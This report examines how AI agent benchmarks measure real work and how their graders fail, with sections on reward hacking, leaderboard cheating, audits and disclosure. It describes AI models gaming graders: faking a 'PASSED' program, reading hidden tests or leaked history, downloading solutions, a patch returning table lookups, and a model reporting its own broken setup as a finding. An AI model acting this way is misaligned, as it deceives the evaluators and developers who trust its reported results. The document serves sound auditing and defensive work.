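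Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The **automation rate** is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is limited evidence that their judgments were reliable because nearly all the work was bad enough to reject. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The team audited every project marked as a success, which protects against false passes better than the agreement rate does. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves and the decisions become harder.

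In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The best agents were by then passing about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified. The index covers mostly visual and audio work and excludes back-end programming, so the two results are compatible. Many of the failures were obvious. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

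The test conditions probably made the first results too low. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later round in which agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in that round. The rise from 2.5% reflects both better models and better conditions, and the published results do not separate their effects.

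Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the 2.5% figure describes agents that are a year out of date. With 240 projects, sampling error alone is about six points either way.

An agent that scored 100% would still be untested on a lot of remote work, because the index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and each agent receives one complete set of instructions. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on benchmarks like this would mean people delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, not that whole professions are automated.

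### Trials of developer speed

Even when an agent's work is acceptable, it may not save time if people spend too long prompting the agent and correcting its output. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

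METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

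A more recent estimate uses company data. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree. Neither the trial nor this estimate can show how many hours a given rise in a benchmark score would save.

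### When rankings carry over

A buyer choosing between two agents needs to know which is better, not how many tasks each will complete. Scores that are too high for every agent can still rank them correctly. METR similarly concedes that its study is no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 allows a small test. It gives Remote Labor Index results for four models, along with their scores on benchmarks for coding (FrontierCode and FrontierSWE), business workflows (AutomationBench) and computer use (OSWorld 2.1):

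| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 | AutomationBench | FrontierSWE v2 | OSWorld 2.1, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 49.1% | 51.4% | 69.9% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 45.5% | 42.5% | 62.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 42.8% | 41.4% | 65.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 32.4% | 31.4% | 56.3% | 83.5% |

FrontierCode and AutomationBench rank the four models in the same order as the freelance projects do. FrontierSWE and OSWorld each swap one neighbouring pair in that order. This agreement is encouraging, but there are only four models, and three of them are from the company that chose which benchmarks to list.

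Larger studies find that agreement depends heavily on what one is ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks using a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1:

reliability = signal ÷ (signal + noise)

Signal is the variance from real differences between the things being ranked, and noise is the variance that could change their order if the tasks or scaffolds were different. On nine of the benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold). For the models alone it was 0.15 to 0.84, because a different scaffold could change which model ranked higher. Absolute scores were much less reliable than rankings.

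Adding tasks to a benchmark does little to make its ranking of models more reliable. Part of the noise comes from some models working better with certain scaffolds, and only testing with more scaffolds reduces that part. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the ranking's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

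Hardy and colleagues then checked their rankings against four other benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A plain average of the nine scores gave a mean τ of 0.463, so about 73% of pairs were in the same order. Adjusting for tasks and scaffolds raised the mean τ to 0.789, or about 89% of pairs. However, three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, and two of the outside benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, are closely related to benchmarks in the original nine.

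Rankings from two benchmarks tend to agree more when the benchmarks test similar work. The studies below report this agreement as Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

- *AgentVQA* (2026) tests how well models understand images that an agent might see. Its spatial-planning ranking of 12 models closely matched that of an interactive benchmark for physical tasks (0.895). Its overall ranking agreed less with three general tests of knowledge and reasoning (0.44 to 0.67).
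- *AgentLens* (2026) ranks 11 models in a code editor by reviews of their transcripts. For the seven models with scores on both, the ranking agreed well with APEX-Agents-AA, a benchmark of professional office work (0.82). Across all 11, it ran slightly against the ranking on τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer-service benchmark (−0.25).
- *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight agents on GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both test whether agents can make code run faster. Agreement was only 0.452, but it rose to 0.762 when the SWE-fficiency results were rescored with a rule like GSO's. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the benchmarks counted results, not from what the agents had done.

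Each study covered so few models that the exact figures could easily change. A ranking can also be wrong when the grader doesn't detect a weakness that one model has more than the others. In METR's study, GPT-5 ranked second of five models on tests but tied for last when maintainers judged the code. A buyer who relied on the tests would have preferred GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4, even though maintainers were more willing to merge Claude Opus 4's code.

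### Measuring progress and predicting success

Scores can usually show that models are improving. The models that scored higher on public benchmarks in 2026 also completed more freelance projects. Almost all of those projects are private, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain this. Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on benchmarks of economically valuable tasks to become more useful in practice too.

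The size of a gain is much less informative. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 13.1 points on FrontierCode but only 3.4 on the Remote Labor Index, while Claude Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points on FrontierCode and 20 on the index. Someone who saw only the FrontierCode scores would have expected the first gap to be the larger one on the index too.

Scores also stop showing differences between models when they bunch near the top. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares ten models' scores on short programming tests before their final training with their performance as coding agents afterwards. Scores on one test, MBPP, ranged only from 67.2 to 86.0, while later performance ranged from 38.8 to 80.6. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.09, so MBPP was almost useless for predicting which models would become good agents.

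Predicting how often an agent will succeed is harder still. In February 2026, the top scores on three benchmarks of professional work were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval, where people compared the AI's work with an expert's. All three consist of tasks with economic value, but their scores differ so widely that none can be treated as the success rate for professional work in general.

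The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that ranked models well but gave unreliable absolute scores. It set the judge's threshold to match human verdicts on four earlier models. Across the models tested, the judge's ranking agreed closely with the human one (ρ = 0.90). But it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human evaluators had given them 6.3% and 8.3%. GPT-5.5 had faked one architectural rendering with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

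Partial credit causes a similar problem. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

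This result looks somewhat worse than it is because the team had removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could already do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that newer models still fell short in November. None of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

### Running a small local comparison

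An organisation that wants to know how an agent would do on its own work can run a small version of METR's study. Suppose a software company is considering an agent that scores 80% on a public benchmark. It could proceed like this:

1. It draws 60 tasks at random from all the bugs its developers fixed in the past three months. Letting developers choose the tasks could bias the sample, as it did in METR's second speed trial.
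2. It gives the agent each bug report and the code from before the fix, and removes any later history that contains the answer.
3. It mixes the agent's 60 patches with the developers' 60, removes names and leftover debugging files, and sends them to reviewers who neither wrote nor approved the original fixes.
4. The reviewers decide whether to accept each patch under a rule that the company wrote down beforehand, and record a reason for each rejection.

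The invented results below count tasks by the verdicts on both patches:

| | Agent's patch accepted | Agent's patch rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's patch accepted | 22 | 26 | 48 |
| Developer's patch rejected | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 27 | 33 | 60 |

The reviewers accepted 27 of the agent's patches (45%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 58%) and 48 of the developers' (80%). The gap is 35 points. Because both patches address the same bug, its standard error depends on the tasks where the verdicts differ. If b is 26, c is 5 and n is 60, then

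standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n = √(31 − 7.35) ÷ 60 ≈ 8.1 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 19 to 51 points. The company can be confident that its reviewers prefer the developers' patches, but not about the size of the difference. Dividing 27 by 48, as METR would, gives an adjusted rate of 56%, with an interval of 42% to 76%. The benchmark's 80% is outside both this interval and the unadjusted one, so it would be a poor forecast of how many first attempts the company could merge.

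The developers' patches had already been through review, so the company should also send the agent the reviewers' comments and let it try again. If reviewers then accept 15 of the 33 rejected patches, the total rises to 42 of 60, or 70%. The company should report both figures and the time people spent reviewing, because an agent that needs long comments on every patch may not save any work.

Sixty tasks are too few to choose between two similar agents. If their patches receive different verdicts on 20 of the tasks, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could be due to chance, and halving that margin would take about four times as many tasks. The company could use public benchmarks of similar work to pick two or three candidates, then have its reviewers assess those.

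## Why evaluation pipelines fall behind, and when to audit them

A company that shortlists agents by their public scores relies on graders that other people build and maintain. The **security gap** is the difference between how much pressure agents and attackers put on those graders and how well the graders are defended. Researchers have proposed several causes, some supported by good evidence and others still only opinion.

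### Causes of the gap

Benchmarks appear faster than people can check them. Wang and colleagues count hundreds of new ones in two years, each with its own grader and sandbox. Reviewers also have to repeat the checks for every new version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that 23 engineers repairing SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours judging the problems that automated audits had flagged in 200 tasks, or about two hours per task.

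Hao Wang, who led the Berkeley audits, blames skipped design work. Wang told Buntz that older software projects had an explicit stage for system design, which many agent benchmarks ignore. This is one researcher's opinion, but SWE-Bench Pro fits it. Its original pipeline ran the grader in the sandbox that the agent had just used. A scripted agent got full marks without fixing anything by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". This design is safe only if agents don't tamper with the sandbox. It also avoids the need for a second container for every run, which may be why builders chose it, but that is a guess.

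Careful review before release does not prevent the problem either. People and language models reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its builders tested it for exploits, but within months it had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues call such a backlog "benchmark maintenance debt". A benchmark can decay even if nobody attacks it, because things outside it, such as software packages and web pages, change after release. Such changes had occurred in 12 of the 28 tasks they repaired.

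There is less evidence about incentives. Researchers plausibly get little credit for maintaining benchmarks, but this is opinion, and the repairs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro both became research papers in late 2026. Developers also have an obvious reason not to look for flaws that raise their own scores, but OpenAI published the audits that discredited two benchmarks on which its models had done well.

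The best-documented cause is that stronger models find flaws that earlier models missed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, searched 3,810 passing runs for deliberate reward hacking. On 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 both passed, they confirmed hacks on 24% of the tasks for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5. Fable 5 hacked 25 tasks that Opus 4.7 passed without hacking, and the reverse happened on only one.

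The rate then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The runs differed in whether agents could reach the internet or the projects' histories, which may explain part of the drop. A model may also be able to exploit a flaw but not do it, so low rates in ordinary runs don't show that a grader has become safer.

Stronger agents also expose faults when they attempt tasks honestly. Dan and colleagues ran four agent setups on every SWE-Bench Pro task and used a model to classify each failure as the agent's fault or the task's. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which an earlier comparison of the instructions, tests and reference solutions had missed. Some faults show up only when an agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) similarly reports that flaws in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in published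 papers, became clear once agents were scoring near the maximum. A corrected version followed.

### Terminal-Bench's leaderboard removals

Maintainers usually deal with exploits one at a time. Zhong and colleagues describe how, after someone discovers an exploit, maintainers remove the submission, patch that grader and move on. The same kinds of exploit then return in other tasks and benchmarks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers had to deal with the same company twice in about six months.

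In early September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a Terminal-Bench result that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, in first place. The maintainers noticed that OpenBlock had changed the time limits. In a post dated 9 September, they explained that longer limits make tasks easier, accepted that the company had acted in good faith, and clarified their documentation (Terminal-Bench, 2025). OpenBlock resubmitted shortly afterwards.

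On 13 March 2026, OB-1 ranked first on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. In *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, Monk Z (2026), who develops a competing agent, describes unpacking OB-1's software and finding obfuscated code. The discovery therefore came from a rival rather than from the maintainers' own checks. According to Terminal-Bench's undated *leaderboard integrity update*, OB-1 contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The maintainers removed it, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

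The update covers two other agents. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, had uploaded each task's tests during setup, which the company called an accident. The maintainers removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit. The third agent, ForgeCode, starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it had downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The maintainers set the scores of those runs to zero. They count downloading the solution as reward hacking by the model and reserve "cheating" for submitters.

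They also announced that submitters must provide a transcript for every passing run, which a judging model checks for reward hacking. Submitters can dispute its findings. These rules make offenders easier to catch, but they don't change the graders, which still have the weakness that let Wang and colleagues pass every Terminal-Bench task they attacked.

Flaws also pass from one benchmark to its successor. In 2025, a user reported that SWE-bench's containers leaked later project history, the same flaw that inflated IQuest-Coder's score. Dan and colleagues cite reports of the same leak in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 and again in 2026. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how Poolside removed this history from its own copies of the tasks and then found further layers of reward hacking. The company concluded that patching could not stop the deepest of these, and that developers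 also have to teach models what counts as cheating.

### When the grader also trains the model

Developers use the same kind of grader to train coding agents. A false pass that would only inflate a leaderboard score also reinforces, in training, whatever the agent did to get it. Training can therefore lead the agent to try an exploit on a larger share of unfinished tasks. That share is u in (1 − c)hu, the formula for how much the exploit adds to a score.

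*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such graders accept wrong patches. In the paper's first version, from June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to pass 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bug, and 14 of them (28.6%) seemed to accept a wrong patch. Rajan later ran the patches and the reference solutions on the same inputs and found that three of the 14 tasks had accepted only the correct fix, which lowered the rate to 22.4%.

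With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate rose to 57.8%. Both attackers had seen the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which an agent in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. A result that differs from the reference solution's isn't always an error. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions gives rates of 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5, both with those lines available.

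Data that developers have already used for training gives more direct evidence. SWE-smith, a project that generates coding tasks, released 5,016 runs that its developers had kept because the patches passed the tests, and had used to train a model. Rajan checked 873 of these patches, and 19.4% behaved differently from the reference solution on a case described in the bug report. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One patch checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. Another dropped security checks from a login service. The share of wrong fixes was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. No person labelled these cases, and a second model's review of the SWE-smith patches would put their share of wrong fixes between 6.4% and 10.5%.

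It is less clear how much harm this does. Rajan makes no claim about it, and cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. But Rajan also cites research in which models that learned reward hacking in real coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly. In any case, mistakes are harder to fix in training than on a leaderboard. Maintainers can rescore an entry, but a developer who finds a bad grader after training may have to train the model again.

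### A schedule for audits

Flaws enter a benchmark at different times, so one audit cannot find them all. The schedule below puts each check at the earliest point where it is useful.

| When | Checks | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decide where the grader runs, what the agent can read and change, and which websites it needs | Builders |
| Before release | Run reference solutions and a do-nothing agent, have a person solve tasks from the instructions alone, attack the graders | Builders and outside reviewers |
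| Each new version | Rerun the reference solutions, replay old exploits, run new attacks and new honest attempts | Maintainers |
| A stronger model arrives | Have it attack the graders, then read its passes and failures in ordinary runs | Maintainers, or the model's developer |

The first row matters most because where the grader runs is the hardest choice to correct later, as the failed patches for shared containers showed.

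Before release, a reference solution shows that a task is solvable, but not that its instructions are complete. Dan and colleagues tested their rewritten instructions more strictly by having an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution write a solution from them. They kept the new instructions only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Benchmark builders could do the same for new tasks.

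New versions of an evaluation pipeline need fresh agent runs as well as replays of old exploits. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the Git command that an agent had used to see protected content, and the replayed command failed as intended. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts.

Repairs need auditing too. When a model wrote new tests to block exploits, Rajan found that 61.9% of those with a clear result failed when run on the reference solution. In one trial, a judging model reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Maintainers should run each new test on both the reference solution and the exploit. Buchanan and colleagues have automated part of this work. A proposed change can trigger a rebuild of the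 task and a run of its reference solution. It also makes sense to run this check on a schedule, because outside software changes between versions.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 shows why audits have to continue after a thorough repair. Dan and colleagues' engineers corrected instructions and discarded tasks with weak tests, but wrote almost no new tests. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the benchmark's 642 tasks, once with the tests visible and once without, and confirmed hacks on 23. The same attacker hacked 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, and only after reading the grader. A hackable task doesn't necessarily produce false passes in practice. In DeepSWE, Rajan hacked 9 of 112 tasks, but judged only 12 of 1,344 passing leaderboard patches to be wrong.

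### Costs and funding

Automated checks cost far less than human time. Rajan's attack with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.43 for 50 tasks, and an audit of 400 runs from one of the training sets cost $2.51. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 404 hours people spent on SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $40,000, or $55 for each of its 731 original tasks. Automation can reduce that cost but not eliminate it, because people still have to separate real faults from false alarms and look for faults the system missed. In a retrospective test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues' system found 71% of the tasks that needed repair, and 57% of the tasks it flagged did need repair.

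Companies that sell or use evaluations already pay for some of this work. Staff at Scale AI and Reflection AI led the SWE-Bench Pro repair, with contracted engineers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute gave grants for the leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Most of these funders develop models that could appear on the leaderboard, which is a conflict of interest. Terminal-Bench reduces the risk by handling fault reports in public, so outsiders can see which reports the maintainers accepted and how they fixed the faults. Grants from organizations with no models to rank would reduce it further. NIST expects that cheating may become a larger threat as models improve, and it wants evaluators to develop shared practices. Public money could support their development.

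### Disclosure and version numbers

Software companies have routines for a similar problem. A researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it privately, and the company has a set period to fix it before the details become public. Many companies pay bounties for such reports and test their products repeatedly.

Benchmark maintainers can borrow much of this. Rajan sent DeepSWE's maintainers a proposed repair for each of the nine hackable tasks, with a test that blocks the hack. Dan and colleagues published countermeasures along with the exploits they had seen. A bounty could reward people who find exploits and people who submit correct solutions that a grader rejects. Maintainers who have kept records of old runs could use the private period to search them for the exploit. NIST points out that public SWE-bench transcripts let outsiders measure how much the project-history leak had affected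 the leaderboard.

Benchmarks differ from software once a fix is public. A browser does the same job after a security update, so users can forget the old version. But a repaired benchmark is a different test, and people keep quoting scores from the old one. The best score on the original SWE-Bench Pro in OpenAI's July audit was 80.3%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on V2. The 19-point difference does not measure progress, because the tasks, instructions, network access and grading all changed.

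Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to tell readers which scores they can compare. In a version number x.y.z, each part has a meaning:

- A change in x means that agents must run again, because the maintainers changed something the agent works with, such as the tasks, instructions or time limits.
- A change in y means that maintainers must regrade the old runs, because only the grader changed.
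- A change in z means that old scores still hold, because the change affected only things like documentation.

Version 4.0 followed 3.0 because the maintainers had changed the time limits and removed eight tasks, two of which the latest models solved every time.

The SWE-Bench Pro repair included changes of the first two kinds. The old grader had failed 44 runs by two models because it could not install its tests over files the agent had edited. The repaired grader could mark those runs again using the saved patches. The repair also corrected the instructions for a task on listing installed Mac applications, which had never told agents to drop the ".app" ending from names. An agent that reads the corrected instructions may write a different program, so it has to attempt the task again.

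Regrading is not enough when the repair closes an exploit, because only a new run can show whether the agent would have passed without the exploit. New runs can take a lot of computation. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) in its run on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

A cheaper way to link two versions of a benchmark is to run a selection of agents on both. Buchanan and colleagues did this when repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0. The overall ranking hardly changed (Spearman's ρ = 0.958), but some agents moved by up to three places and the two weakest scored lower. An old score can therefore still show roughly where an agent ranked, but not whether that agent would outperform one with a similar score on the new version.

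## Publishing a score with its audit

A version number tells readers which scores they can compare, but not how many of the passes behind a score are sound. In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule to fill that gap: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score wherever people quote it, and it has four main parts:

- the results of the audit, including how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed
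- the hidden requirements, meaning details that the tests demand but the task descriptions leave out
- the leakage checks, meaning what the builders did to keep answers away from models
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra gives the example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't know that the model may have memorised some of the answers, or that OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark. A second score would help reveal memorisation. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two sets of short programming problems, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most and least similar to their training data.

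These four parts mostly describe the benchmark, so its maintainers could supply them once, for all agents. But an agent can still copy the answers to sound tasks, so Shao and colleagues also ask for evidence about the runs. They want anyone reporting a score to state what the agent could and could not see, keep the transcripts, confirm that the submitted work is valid, give the share of runs audited, and measure score inflation where a comparison exists. Neither list includes a hack rate, which readers need to judge how well the grader would resist an agent that attacked it.

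### What developers and evaluators disclose now

Most published scores come with much less. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimal settings another team would need to repeat the evaluation, such as the limit on the length of the model's output. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits, and found neither for any result. The true figures could be somewhat better, because some developers may have disclosed settings in a footnote that the team's software didn't collect.

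Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

System cards, the long documents developers publish with new models, can be more informative. Digital Applied (2026) describes the coding results in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Anthropic averaged five trials and disclosed that it took competitors' scores from their system cards without rerunning the tests. It also disclosed that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials triggered a safety refusal, after which the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over.

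That last detail affects how to read a table from R&D World (2026), which lists 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 88.0% for Mythos 5. Without the disclosure, a reader would probably take the 3.7-point gap for a difference in ability, but Anthropic attributes it to the safeguards. The same row gives GPT-5.5 83.4% "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own scaffold, so Fable 5's 0.9-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better model.

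Both companies also publish their corrections. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a public change log, and Anthropic lists the changes to the Fable 5 card since its earlier version.

Other disclosures fall short. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. Ganhotra points to scores on private benchmarks. In May 2026, for example, the coding company Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with a score that nobody outside the company can check.

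Even internet access often goes unstated. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access when it learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without. It relied on the transcripts because it had found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation. CAISI's cheating review is a good model. In it, CAISI gives the number of tasks, the models and the confirmed cases for each benchmark, and warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

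Among leaderboards, Terminal-Bench comes closest to a full audit trail. It has version numbers and public fault reports, and it requires transcripts for every pass. Official guidance is voluntary and still developing. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. In July, an international best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) excluded agent evaluations and referred readers to that draft, among other sources.

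### A filled-in report

The report below is for an invented benchmark of 200 coding tasks. Its maintainers had repaired the grader before the agent's run.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | 2.1.0, run on 2–4 November 2026, audit finished on 20 November |
| Agent | Named model and scaffold, one attempt per task |
| Internet access | Software installation only |
| Raw score | 150 of 200 (75.0%) |
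| Broken tasks | 20, of which the agent passed 8 |
| Reasons | 13 hidden requirements, 5 tests that check too little, 2 environments that fail to start |
| Transcript coverage | All 150 passes, 25 of the 50 failures |
| Cheated passes | 12, including 2 on broken tasks |
| Corrected score | 132 of 180 (73.3%, 95% interval 66.9% to 79.8%) |
| Score on newer tasks | 84 of 120 (70.0%) |
| Hack rate | 63 of 180 (35.0%) before repair, 9 of 180 (5.0%) after |
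| Attacker and budget | Named model with the grader's code, three attempts per task in each round, $864 |
| Correct solutions accepted after repair | 88 of 90 |
| Not checked | Whether honest passes contain errors that the tests miss |

Removing the broken tasks leaves 150 − 8 = 142 passes on 200 − 20 = 180 tasks, or 78.9%. In the 12 cheated passes, the agent had installed a newer release of the software and copied the fix from it. Two of these were on broken tasks, which are already gone, so the auditor subtracts only 10:

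corrected score = (142 − 10) ÷ 180 = 73.3%

Subtracting all 12 would remove two passes twice and give 72.2%. The corrected score is only 1.7 points below the raw one because the two corrections largely offset each other. Removing broken tasks added 3.9 points, and discounting cheated passes subtracted 5.6. The agent might have passed some of the ten tasks behind those discounted passes without cheating, but only a rerun could show this.

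The interval comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

standard error = √(0.733 × 0.267 ÷ 180) ≈ 3.3 points

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.5 points, either way. It treats the 180 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks, so it describes how the agent would do on such tasks in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating such assumptions explicitly. A summary by Future Ethics explains that evaluators often confuse accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with accuracy on similar questions, and calculate the interval for one while reporting the other. For the 180 tasks alone, the uncertainty comes from the agent's inconsistency between attempts, which a single attempt per task cannot measure. The interval also doesn't account for any mistakes the auditors made.

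The newer tasks postdate the model's training data, so they are the cleaner subset that Ganhotra asks for. The agent passed 70.0% of them and 80.0% of the older tasks (48 of 60). The 10-point gap could come from memorised answers or from the older tasks being easier, but its 95% interval runs from −3 to 23 points, so it could also be chance.

The attack cost $0.80 per attempt, so 180 tasks with 3 attempts per task in each of 2 rounds cost $864. The report has to identify the attacker because hack rates depend heavily on which model attacks and whether it has the grader's code. The auditor doesn't subtract the hack rate from the score because that rate measures what an attacker could do, not what this agent did.

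### Which tasks to count, and who decides

Reporting both scores is better than deleting the 20 broken tasks and publishing only 73.3%, because reviewers disagree about which tasks are broken, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. If the maintainers also publish a label for every task, readers who disagree with a label can recalculate the score.

Exclusions are also easy to abuse. If the developer in the example persuaded the maintainers to drop ten more tasks that its agent had failed, the score would rise to 132 ÷ 170 = 77.6% with no change in the agent. Maintainers can prevent this by settling the list of excluded tasks before they see an agent's results, or at least by using the same list for every agent.

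No single party is well placed to do the whole audit. The benchmark's builders know the tasks best, but they missed the faults the first time. The laboratory has the transcripts and the computing power, but it gains from a high score. An outsider may have no stake in the result but often lacks access. It is most practical for the builders to judge the tasks, the laboratory to review its own transcripts, and an outsider to recheck a random sample.

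Even a small sample is a useful check. If the laboratory had not reported the ten cheated passes among the 142, an outsider who read 30 of those transcripts, chosen at random, would have had a 91% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. Laboratories already admit outsiders for related work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows in its contents list that the Claude Mythos 5.2 card includes a METR report on the model's capabilities.

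Auditors also have to decide how much to publish about their exploits. They can release the hack rate and the type of flaw immediately, since readers need both to interpret existing scores. They can withhold the working exploit code until the maintainers have repaired the grader. If nobody maintains the benchmark, it is safer to warn people against quoting its scores and give the code only to researchers who ask. CAISI suggests a similar restriction for written solutions to benchmark tasks.

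### Public and private test sets

Keeping tasks private makes it much harder for answers to reach training data or the web. But it also stops outsiders from finding broken tasks, and transcripts have to stay private too because they reveal the tasks. Both large audits of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, OpenAI's and the one on LessWrong, were possible only because anyone could download the tasks.

Keeping tasks private doesn't fully protect a benchmark either. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 held-out tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but not read. The programs come from public projects, so models may have seen the source code in training. Vetto replies that having seen code doesn't mean a model can reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. This is plausible, but hard for outsiders to test because the tasks are hidden.

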